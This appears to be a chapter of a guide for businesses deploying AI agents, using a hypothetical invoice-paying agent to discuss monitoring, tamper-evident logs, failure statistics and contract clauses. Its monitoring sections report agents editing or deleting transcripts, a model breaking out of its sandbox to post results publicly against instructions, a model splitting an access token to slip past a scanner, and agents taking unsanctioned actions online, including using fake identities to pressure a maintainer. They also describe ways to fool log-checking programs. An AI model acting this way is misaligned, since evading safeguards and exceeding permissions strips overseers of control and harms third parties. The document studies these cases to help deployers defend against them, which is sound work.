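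Most deployers will get a summary, which costs the least. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim under test, the exact system and harness, the effort allowed, and the checks for problems such as reward hacking and the model recognising that it is being tested. A deployer can check a summary against the same list, and also look for the date, the examiner's access, and whether the provider could redact or approve the text. If the summary names only the underlying model, the examiner probably never tested the agent. If it reports no failures but omits the number of attempts, the deployer cannot calculate even a rough bound on the failure rate.

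The wholesaler enters the security firm's result on its worksheet beside "how the agent treats hostile invoices it has not yet met", with the date and a note that any change to the model, prompt, tools or PDF reader invalidates the result. The other two entries are still missing. If the provider changes the prompt seven weeks later without mentioning it, the wholesaler will keep relying on a test of an agent it no longer uses.

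## Behavioural monitoring: what a record of the agent's actions can show

Behavioural monitoring covers whichever version of the agent is in use, so it stays up to date even after an unannounced change to the prompt, which would make the security firm's test outdated.

To monitor the agent, the wholesaler has to decide which actions matter, get a record of them that the agent did not write, and compare that record with the agent's own log. It then has to examine any mismatches and act on them.

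### Choosing which actions to record

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists agent events worth logging, including messages in and out, tool calls, permission checks, credential use, memory changes and network requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Under its guidance, developers build the logging, and deployers configure it for their own use, protect the logs and set up alerts.

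Logging every step in full costs money, exposes private data and produces more entries than anyone will read. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a proposal without experiments, suggests varying the protection of records by risk. An organisation would protect routine messages in periodic batches, but protect events such as human approvals, permission changes, data transfers and actions on outside systems immediately and individually. For the wholesaler, every payment belongs in the second group, as does any change to the agent's notes about a supplier's bank details.

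Each entry also needs enough detail to show what the action did. An entry that reads "Paid Hansen Ltd" does not show which account received the money. Zhao found this gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum log fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. The wholesaler should ask for the account number, amount, invoice number and time. It should also ask for one identifier that appears in every record of the same payment, so that a program can match them.

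### Who writes the record

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, most agents keep their log in a simple file, which is less protected than an operating system's own logs and which a malicious tool can overwrite. The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, which Brömme cites, also documented attempts by the agents to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

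An *independent record* is one written by a component that neither the agent nor its harness controls. The best place to get one is a point the action has to pass through. A payment has to pass through the bank, so the wholesaler's bank statement is an independent record of payments. A payments dashboard from the provider is not independent if it takes its figures from the harness's log.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, which adds entries without overwriting old ones, but the harness wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

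A language model audited the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found no independent record. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit left out closed products such as Claude Code, so the wholesaler cannot use it to learn what records its own provider keeps.

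### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

When a provider says its log is tamper-proof, it usually means that the harness signs the log or links its entries in a hash chain, as in State E of the email case. A chain exposes later edits only if someone outside the company holds a recent hash. Otherwise, the company could rewrite the whole chain. Brömme would place such hashes on a blockchain. Software would capture an event, put it in a standard form, compute its hash and record the hash outside the organisation. The standard form matters because two programs that order the same fields differently would otherwise get different hashes.

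None of this reveals an entry that the harness left out, and the chain preserves any false entry the harness wrote. Brömme accepts both limits.

Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and altered the harness to falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never produced, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

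Logs also lose entries by accident. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, unmodified. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or used an argument that the harness did not accept, the harness rejected the reply and requested another, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. If an invoice agent's harness had the same fault and rejected an attempted payment to a fraudster because of a badly formed argument, the log would not show the attempt.

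Such gaps were uncommon across the study. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader could not have told from a record alone whether it was misleading.

### How well readers detect an altered record

The wholesaler might hope that an experienced auditor or a good language model would notice something odd in a false log. Dai and colleagues tested this with 115 records of coding runs. They copied each record and changed the copy in one place by removing, rewriting or inventing an entry. Three language models and a panel of twenty people then read originals and altered copies without knowing which was which. Three people read each copy, and their majority verdict was used.

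| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most altered copies, but it also wrongly flagged two in five of the unaltered records. The size of the change made little difference to Claude's detection rate.

These rates apply to careful tampering. The researchers revised their method five times, until a strong model shown both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. Cruder tampering would be easier to catch, and newer models may be better at detecting tampering.

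The same models were good at explaining what had happened in a run, and from the record they correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But each overstated the share of its evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A deployer that has a language model review its agent's logs will therefore get a convincing account of events, but no reliable indication of how well the evidence supports it.

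### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues then added a second record, which they call a ledger. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they placed recorders at both points. One logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to the ledger or reach the model by another route.

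A program compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the record was an invention or a rewrite. The program needed a short list of exemptions for text that a harness properly writes itself, such as an error message.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before any of the records existed. They then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5 for a total of 84 runs and made 66 altered records from the results. The comparison detected 64 of the altered records. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The check for omissions flagged 15 unaltered records, all from SWE-agent, because the harness had in fact dropped something. In a later test of two more harnesses under the same rules, the comparison detected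 52 of 56 altered records and falsely flagged none of 56 unaltered ones.

It is important to fix the exemptions in advance, because a company that writes them after a mismatch appears can explain away almost anything. In an earlier test on 115 other altered records, the comparison flagged 109. It also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when the researchers used only the exemptions they had named beforehand, but only one when they added exemptions after seeing the records.

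A fabricator who knows the rules can also exploit them. The researchers gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add a false entry that the comparison would miss. The model never succeeded with new text, but it succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the program checked only whether the sentence had occurred. A one-line change that let each genuine sentence count only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it falsely flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. With invoices, the same trick would be to log one genuine approval twice, so the wholesaler should let each approval match only one payment.

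In another test, the harness falsified what the model saw as well as the record. It changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result. The other recorder had logged the test program's exit code, which indicates whether a program succeeded or failed, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For a deployer, a complete transcript of what the model read and wrote is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of what happened in the world. The wholesaler has such evidence in its bank statement, although it does not have the transcript.

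The experiments covered only five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. The researchers also assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. If the wholesaler's provider ran both the harness and the ledger, the wholesaler would have to trust the provider to run both honestly. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers checked the ledger against OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched. A provider that rents its model could offer its customers the same check.

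The wholesaler has a simpler check, which is to compare the agent's log with the bank statement. Suppose the statement lists 20,000 payments in a month and the log lists 19,998. Both unlogged payments went to accounts on the supplier list, so the claim about payees still holds. The wholesaler finds that the bank's connection timed out twice, and each time the harness sent the payment again and logged only the second attempt, so two suppliers were paid twice. A payment in the log but not on the statement may be late or rejected, or it may never have existed. Payments made on the last evening of the month will appear on the next statement, so the wholesaler should write down in advance how many days' delay it allows.

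Comparing the log with account records in both directions tests whether the recorded payments happened and whether the log includes every payment. Zhao points out that financial auditors treat these as separate questions. The comparison cannot reveal a payment from an account the wholesaler does not know the agent can use. The wholesaler should therefore ask the provider for a list of every credential the agent holds, and check with its banks that the list is complete.

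### What a month without a bad payment proves

Suppose the wholesaler compares every payment with the supplier list for a month and finds no payment to an unlisted account among 20,000. If each payment has the same chance *q* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no bad payment is (1 − *q*)^20,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

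(1 − *q*)^20,000 = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 3 / 20,000 = 0.015%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Even after a month in which the check found no bad payments, the wholesaler would expect about three in the next 20,000 if the true rate were at the upper bound. The bound also assumes that the check catches every bad payment. If it caught only 75%, the bound would rise to 4 in 20,000.

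More importantly, the calculation works only if next month's invoices resemble last month's, and an attacker can make sure they don't. A fraudster who discovers in June which wording the agent obeys can send 50 invoices with that wording in July, and the 20,000 ordinary invoices from May provide almost no evidence of how the agent will treat those 50.

The bound can also be less reliable if the wholesaler chooses when to quote it. If the wholesaler checks the count every day, restarts it after each bad payment, and quotes the bound whenever it looks good, the bound will be wrong more often than the promised one time in 20. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that stays valid however often a developer checks it. The developer chooses a threshold and a confidence level, checks the bound after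 every test, and stops testing once it falls below the threshold.

Their bound concerns a different quantity, the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Statisticians have long studied the same problem when estimating how likely the next animal observed is to belong to an unrecorded species. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the wholesaler had found five kinds of mistake in 20,000 payments, and two of those kinds had occurred only once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next payment would be 2 in 20,000. This figure is often more useful, because a deployer can fix or prepare for the failures it already knows about.

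It depends on the same condition, though, since the basic version needs tests drawn from the inputs the agent will meet in use, and those inputs must not change. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between the test inputs and those met in use, but the targets of fraud don't know what fraudsters will send next.

### What a short test can miss

A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

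Ten in 122 is about 8.2%. If every run had that chance independently, a test of 30 runs would show nothing 8% of the time:

(1 − 10/122)^30 ≈ 0.08

A tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

The rate of unsanctioned actions varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used only one model, unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs with other models. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, there is about a 42% chance that a 30-run test would include no unsanctioned actions.

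The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. When failures cluster like this, a short test is more likely to miss them than the formula suggests.

None of these rates would carry over to an invoice agent. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but OpenAI notes that nobody told the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet. A deployer can avoid that omission by writing down its rules before counting violations.

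### Telling real alerts from false ones

Comparing account numbers with a list is exact, so it raises almost no false alarms. Other bad payments pass this check and take judgement to recognise, since a supplier may inflate a price or a fraudster may trick an employee into adding an account to the list. Suppose the wholesaler runs a program that scores every payment for suspicious features, catches 75% of bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

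In a month with 4 bad payments among 20,000, the program would catch 3 on average. It would also wrongly flag about 200 (1%) of the other 19,996, so 3 of its 203 alerts, or 1.5%, would be real. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 34 hours a month, and the reviewer might stop looking closely after the first hundred false ones. If its misses are independent, the program would have about a 32% chance of catching all four bad payments.

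Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce false alarms but also catch less fraud. The wholesaler would probably do better to score fewer payments. If it is mainly worried about new accounts added by trickery, it could score only payments to accounts added in the past 60 days. If those make up 2% of payments, the program would check 400 and raise about 4 false alarms, while still catching 3 of 4 bad payments of that kind. Other kinds of fraud would need a separate check.

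If 10 of 1,000 logs were false, the readers in the *Hearsay* experiments would also flag more honest logs than false ones. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about five of the false logs and about 50 honest ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag eight or nine of the false logs and more than 400 honest ones.

Vendors often quote a detection rate without a false-alarm rate. The wholesaler can measure both rates itself by planting false entries and checking the alerts on ordinary payments. If it plants 40 false entries and the program catches 30, the true detection rate is probably between 60% and 86%. Someone other than the person who tuned the program should plant the entries.

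### Failures that develop over a long run

A sequence of actions can break a rule even when each action passes its check, as with the invoice that an agent pays in five parts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures like this in a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed these failures, which appeared during limited use inside the company.

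In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit the results publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to isolate it, then posted the results. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

Another case shows why checking single actions is not enough. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

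OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. That rating is open to question, because in one missed case the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and only a timeout prevented damage. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the test used a small set of failures it already knew about.

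The wholesaler can apply the same lesson without access to the model. It can add up each supplier's payments over a week, compare them with the purchase orders, and look for invoices that were paid more than once. It should also expect to find failures in its first months with the agent that did not appear in the security firm's 300 invoices, and could give the agent only a few suppliers at first.

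### Reading the model's reasoning

In the token case, the model wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor that read this text would have had little difficulty detecting the attempt.

Developers generally say that such monitoring is useful but not reliable enough to be the only check. The written reasoning is already incomplete, and training that punishes suspicious reasoning may teach a model to omit it while behaving as before. Even a long transcript may not show what an agent believed. After reviewing its runs, AISI could not say with certainty when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and when it believed it was in a fictional test.

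The hypothetical provider does not show the wholesaler any reasoning text. It might agree to monitor this text and report what it finds. Such monitoring would be useful if it led to a warning, but a monthly report of "no concerns" would be one more declaration by the provider.

### Alerting and blocking

AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI was alerted by general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, rather than by anything the agents had reported. AISI stopped the runs within an hour but did not tell OpenAI until six days later. It concedes that this monitoring detected the behaviour only after it had happened, and that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

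A monitor that alerts reports an action without stopping it, while a gateway, which every action of a certain kind must pass through, can block the action. OpenAI's long-run monitor falls between the two, because it can pause a session before the next action, but several actions may already have happened by then.

A post on Data Protection Report argues that ordinary code should limit in advance which tools an agent may call, and that detection after the event is the wrong layer to rely on. The post is an opinion piece not backed by tests, but its argument is strong for exact rules such as the supplier list. For rules that need judgement, a deployer still has to rely on people and alerts.

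False alarms also do more harm at a gateway. If the wholesaler used its scoring program to block payments, it would hold up about 200 genuine ones a month, and suppliers would complain. It is therefore better to block actions with exact rules and use uncertain scores to raise alerts. Zhao argues that asking someone to approve every action one at a time may invite automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. A reviewer might give more attention to a defined batch of payments to named accounts, and a program can still check each payment against what the reviewer approved.

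A gateway works only if nothing can go around it. OpenAI reports that Irregular, which tests its models' cyber abilities, told the models in one exercise that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. The wholesaler should test any gateway by trying to send one forbidden payment through it and another around it. A gateway that passes also provides an independent record of everything it allowed or refused.

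In the invented case, the wholesaler cannot install one because the provider keeps the credentials for the agent's bank account and the bank carries out each payment within minutes. The wholesaler settles for alerts. Every evening, a program downloads the day's payments from the bank, compares them with the supplier list and the agent's log, and sends any mismatch to two named people.

They need to know beforehand what to do. The wholesaler owns the bank account, so it can have the bank freeze the account even though the provider holds the credentials. It writes down that one payment to an unlisted account is enough reason for a freeze, that either person may order one, and that they must save the invoice, the log and the statement before anyone restarts the agent. It also keeps a manual way to pay urgent invoices, because staff will hesitate to stop an agent if that means nobody gets paid.

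How much this saves depends on how the losses are spread over time. If the expected €2 million a year came evenly over 250 working days, stopping the agent on the first evening would limit the loss to about €8,000. But a fraudster who knows about the evening check will prefer one large payment in the morning. If the bank cannot recall that money, the wholesaler will have to recover it from the provider, and its chances of doing so depend on what the provider has promised.

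## Contractual commitment: what a promise adds

The wholesaler's best chance of recovering a wrong payment from the provider is a clause requiring the provider to repay it. A contract can also require the provider to share information the wholesaler cannot get by itself, and can let the wholesaler stop using the agent without penalty. Financial regulation makes some of these terms compulsory for banks, but most other deployers have to negotiate them.

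Two public buyers have published clauses that a private deployer can borrow. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template for public bodies. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that the template is non-binding, and *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, from the law firm Cooley, describes it as useful to private buyers too. In the United States, a new clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and the model will receive or produce government data.

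### Clauses that produce evidence

The wholesaler needs to hear about changes to the agent to know when the security firm's test result has expired. Under the GSA clause, a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as adding or replacing a model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the contractor has seven days to report a change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. With the same deadline, the wholesaler's agent could make about 4,700 payments before the wholesaler heard about the change.

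The definition of a change matters as much as the deadline. The EU template defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the supplier did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. To decide whether a new system prompt qualifies, the supplier must first judge whether the prompt affects compliance, which is what the buyer would want to check. In a June 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI promises notice when an update materially reduces functionality. An update that made an agent more likely to follow instructions in documents might count as an improvement, even though it would alarm the wholesaler. A deployer is better off writing its own list of invalidating changes into the contract.

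Notice is more useful if the deployer can try the new version before the switch. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called for contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer agencies 30 days' access to a major new version alongside the old one, and 15 days for a minor one. The final clause is weaker on this point, requiring the contractor to make best efforts to provide access to the successor when a supplier withdraws a model. With a 30-day overlap, the wholesaler could rerun its 300 hostile invoices before the new version made any payments.

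The absence of a notice is weak evidence that nothing changed, because Facchini found that some model providers have missed their own notice periods. The wholesaler could ask for a signed monthly statement that lists the version in service and any changes. A provider that forgets to send a notice can claim it was an oversight, but an officer who signs a false statement would find that harder to claim.

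A contract can also require notice of incidents. The GSA clause gives the contractor 72 hours from discovery to report an incident that may affect government data, then requires daily updates. The contractor must also preserve the evidence for 90 days. The wholesaler should ask for notice of incidents at other customers too. If a fraudster finds wording that the agent obeys at another company, the same wording will probably work on the wholesaler's copy, and the wholesaler could not learn this in advance from its own records.

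The contract should also state which logs the deployer will receive and when. The EU template requires the system to record events automatically, and the supplier must keep any logs it controls and hand them over when the contract ends. Real-time access is optional, so a buyer that deletes that line may wait years for the log. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the GSA clause requires a summary of the steps that an agent recorded but no account of the model's internal reasoning. The clause also excludes metadata and logs from the model outputs that the government owns, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so a buyer that owns "all outputs" may not own the log. A log clause gives the wholesaler a record to compare with its bank statement, though even a generous clause cannot ensure that the harness writes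 a complete one.

Audit rights vary more than any other term. TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms*, a blog post from a company that rates contracts, reports that most AI terms do not mention them. Under the EU template, the buyer may audit once a year and after any substantial modification, interview staff and visit the supplier's premises. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The buyer can also publish the conclusions, which some examiners of the largest AI companies cannot do. If the supplier misses the deadline for fixing a fault, it is automatically in default.

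GSA relies more on the buyer's own tests. The government may run automated assessments of the model, and the March draft specified testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That phrase is worth copying because it rules out testing a specially prepared version. A June draft did not require contractors to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still entitles the government to request some documentation and testing methods, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The wholesaler could similarly request the provider's tests with hostile invoices, which would supply an item missing from its worksheet without exposing the model.

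### What a notice clause needed in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

If a contract had required OpenAI to notify the government within 72 hours of discovering the access, OpenAI would have had to report by 3 September at the latest, and possibly by 4 August. The government would have heard one to five weeks sooner. But at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period. To shorten it, a contract would have to require the provider to look for such access, for example by reviewing each outside system within seven days of its agents contacting it. With a 72-hour notice deadline after that, the government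 would have heard by 28 June.

The event that triggers the duty to notify also matters. GSA requires notice of a material violation within 72 hours of "actual knowledge", so a contractor can delay notice by investigating slowly. The March draft's rule for incidents is a better model because it covered "any confirmed or suspected incident". A clause limited to the customer's own data could miss an incident, because an agent may do damage on a website unrelated to the customer.

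The most serious limit of a contract is that it generally gives rights only to the parties that sign it. An organisation whose website an agent enters may have no contract with the agent's operator, and so no notice clause to invoke. A customer could require the provider to warn the owner of any outside system its agent enters, but the owner might be unable to enforce that promise, and only legislation can reliably give everyone an enforceable right to such a warning.

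### Clauses that move or limit the loss

A *warranty* is a promise that something is or will be true, and the buyer can usually claim damages if it proves false. The wholesaler wants the provider to warrant that the agent will never pay an account that is not on the supplier list. The provider might prefer to warrant a rate, because language models are unpredictable. The EU template allows for this by requiring tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, and it has a blank annex for the required accuracy. For payments, though, "never" is easier to enforce, because a single line on the bank statement can establish a breach. A failure rate above one in 1,000 would be harder to prove, because the parties would have to agree on which invoices count.

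An *indemnity* is usually a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the buyer. The one in the EU template covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights. A salesperson who says "you're fully indemnified" may mean only this clause. If the agent pays €500,000 to a fraudster, the wholesaler loses its own money and no such claim arises, so the wholesaler would recover nothing under this indemnity.

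Indemnities can also protect the provider. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms for AI coding tools, found that Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all require their users to indemnify them in various circumstances. OpenAI's indemnity for business customers lapses if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. Such conditions are reasonable in principle, since a fully covered customer might become careless, but they give the provider grounds to dispute a claim after a loss. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also exclude beta services from indemnity, so a deployer that switches on a preview feature may lose its cover without noticing.

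Most contracts limit the total the provider owes, often to one year's fees (a *liability cap*), and separately exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The wholesaler would want the contract to state that money sent to the wrong account is a direct loss, because the provider might otherwise argue that the fraudster caused it. Courts in many countries refuse to apply a cap to deliberate fraud, which is another reason to ask for signed monthly statements.

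Suspension and exit clauses reduce the loss rather than shifting it to another party. Without a way to leave the contract, a deployer has little use for evidence that it should. Under the GSA clause, the government may suspend use of the model at any time without first proving a breach. If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order, which would be €60,000 on the wholesaler's annual fee. The contractor must also let the government export its data in open formats.

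These clauses don't help if another document overrides them. A provider's standard terms may disclaim every warranty and state that they prevail over anything else the parties sign. Mondaq reports that GSA resolved this by giving its clause priority over all the contractor's commercial agreements, which annoyed the industry. A private deployer needs a similar provision in its own contract.

### What standard terms promise

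Few deployers can dictate terms as the US government does, so most start from the vendor's terms. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with those for software as a service (SaaS), which is ordinary software rented over the internet.

| Term | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
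| Vendor commits to follow all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only a third of the AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims. The data come from TermScout, which sells contract certification, and Mack gives neither the number of AI contracts nor the size of the caps. Large customers may also negotiate better terms than those in the vendor's first draft. Even with these limits, the gap in documentation warranties is wide enough to take seriously. Five in six AI vendors did not warrant that the product does what its manual describes, which is about the least a buyer can ask for.

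ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's business terms disclaim any guarantee that the services will meet customers' requirements or that OpenAI will correct defects. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of several generative AI services as they stood on 6 November 2025. None of the terms described the service's quality or clearly defined its functions, and all allowed the provider to change the service without notice.

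Liability caps tend to be low. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)* reports that most SaaS contracts cap liability at twelve months' fees, though it says there is no settled benchmark yet for clauses specific to AI. ConductAtlas lists the same twelve-month limit for the AI company Cohere. In the terms that *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* examined, Anthropic's limit was the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid. The wholesaler pays €240,000 a year in fees, which is 12% of the €2 million it expects to lose if the provider's claim is false.

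### Whether a promise is evidence

A promise to pay moves the loss to the provider, but some buyers also treat it as evidence that the agent is safe. They reason that a provider with an unsafe agent would not risk making the promise. *Dream machine* (2026) applies this reasoning to copyright. It calls a company's willingness to indemnify customers the clearest signal that the company obtained consent for its training data, and gives Adobe, Microsoft and Google as examples.

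Economists call an action a *signal* if it reveals something about whoever takes it because it is harder or more expensive for some people than for others. A warranty is a signal because a provider whose product fails more often expects to pay out more.

Suppose there are two providers, one careful and one careless. From what each knows about its own agent, the careful provider puts the chance that its claim about payees is false at 2%, and the careless one at 30%. Each would earn €90,000 a year from the wholesaler before any compensation, and the wholesaler will rent only from a provider that promises to repay the whole €2 million. The careful provider expects to pay 2% of €2 million, or €40,000, which leaves a profit of €50,000. The careless one expects to pay €600,000 and would lose €510,000, so it declines. The wholesaler can therefore infer from a signature that the provider is careful.

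More generally, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the careful and careless providers' chances that the claim is false, *m* what either would earn from the contract, and *R* what it expects to pay if the claim is false. Only the careful provider signs when

*q*₁*R* < *m* < *q*₂*R*

With these numbers, *R* has to lie between €300,000 and €4.5 million. Above that range even the careful provider refuses to sign, and below it both providers sign, so the wholesaler learns nothing from the signature.

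A warranty can also change behaviour after signing, because a provider that must pay for failures has a reason to prevent them. The strength of this incentive also depends on *R*. A fix that cut the careless provider's chance of failure from 30% to 10% would save the wholesaler €400,000 a year in expected losses, but would save the provider only a fifth of *R*.

### How much the wholesaler would recover

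To get paid, the wholesaler has to notice the breach, prove it and collect the money, and it cannot collect more than the cap:

expected recovery = chance of detection × chance of proof × chance of collection × the smaller of loss and cap

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For the invoice agent, assume a 60% chance of detection, a 50% chance of proof and a 90% chance of collection. These are assumptions for illustration and do not come from data. With the cap at a year's fees, the result is

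0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × €240,000 = €64,800

That is about 3% of the €2 million loss.

The wholesaler compares every payment with its supplier list each evening, but the detection figure allows for a failed download, an employee who dismisses a mismatch as a late update to the list, and a claim that arrives after the contract's deadline. Raising the figure to 95% would lift the expected recovery to only €102,600, about 5% of the loss.

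Proof is difficult even with a bank statement showing where the money went, because the provider can reply that an employee altered the list, someone else used the credentials, or the wholesaler ignored the instructions for use. Much of the evidence on those points is in the harness's log, which the provider writes. The wholesaler could ask for a clause that presumes the agent made any payment from its dedicated account unless the provider proves otherwise. If the clause raised the chance of proof to 90% and the chance of detection stayed at 95%, the expected recovery would be €184,680.

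Because of the cap, the wholesaler would recover only €240,000 even if detection, proof and collection were certain, and would lose the remaining €1.76 million. It would also have legal costs, which the formula leaves out and which could exceed the value of a small claim.

### When the promise tells the buyer nothing

With *R* at €64,800, the careless provider would expect to pay 30% of that, or €19,440, and would still make more than €70,000 from the contract. Both providers would therefore sign, which defeats the argument that an unsafe one would not dare to sign. Even with perfect enforcement, the careless provider would expect to pay €72,000 under a €240,000 cap, which is less than it earns. At the assumed chances of detection, proof and collection, the cap would have to be about €1.1 million for the careless provider to decline.

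The same thing happens without a cap if nobody can detect a breach. A dishonest provider risks almost nothing by promising "We delete your invoices after 30 days", because the customer will probably never find out if it keeps them. A promise about payees is more informative, since a breach appears on a bank statement that the provider does not control. The wholesaler should therefore push hardest for warranties on what it can check itself, and treat the rest as declarations.

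A provider can promise compensation that it would be unable to pay. Suppose a start-up has €3 million in assets and 100 customers with contracts like the wholesaler's. One hostile instruction that works on the shared agent could hit them all in the same week, and 100 claims of €240,000 would come to €24 million. Each customer would get about €30,000, or 12.5% of what it was owed. The assumed 90% chance of collection is therefore much more realistic when a failure affects one customer than when it affects all of them. A start-up close to bankruptcy may find a large uncapped promise attractive, because the promise wins customers now and the owners can lose nothing beyond the company itself.

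Finally, a customer can learn from a provider's signature only what the provider knows. A provider that rents its model may believe the model's failure rate is 2% when it is 30%.

The indemnities described in *Dream machine* have a similar weakness. Adobe, Microsoft and Google could afford to settle many copyright claims, so their promises may reflect their ability to cover the losses rather than what they know about their training data. The paper cites reporting that Adobe's training material included AI-generated images.

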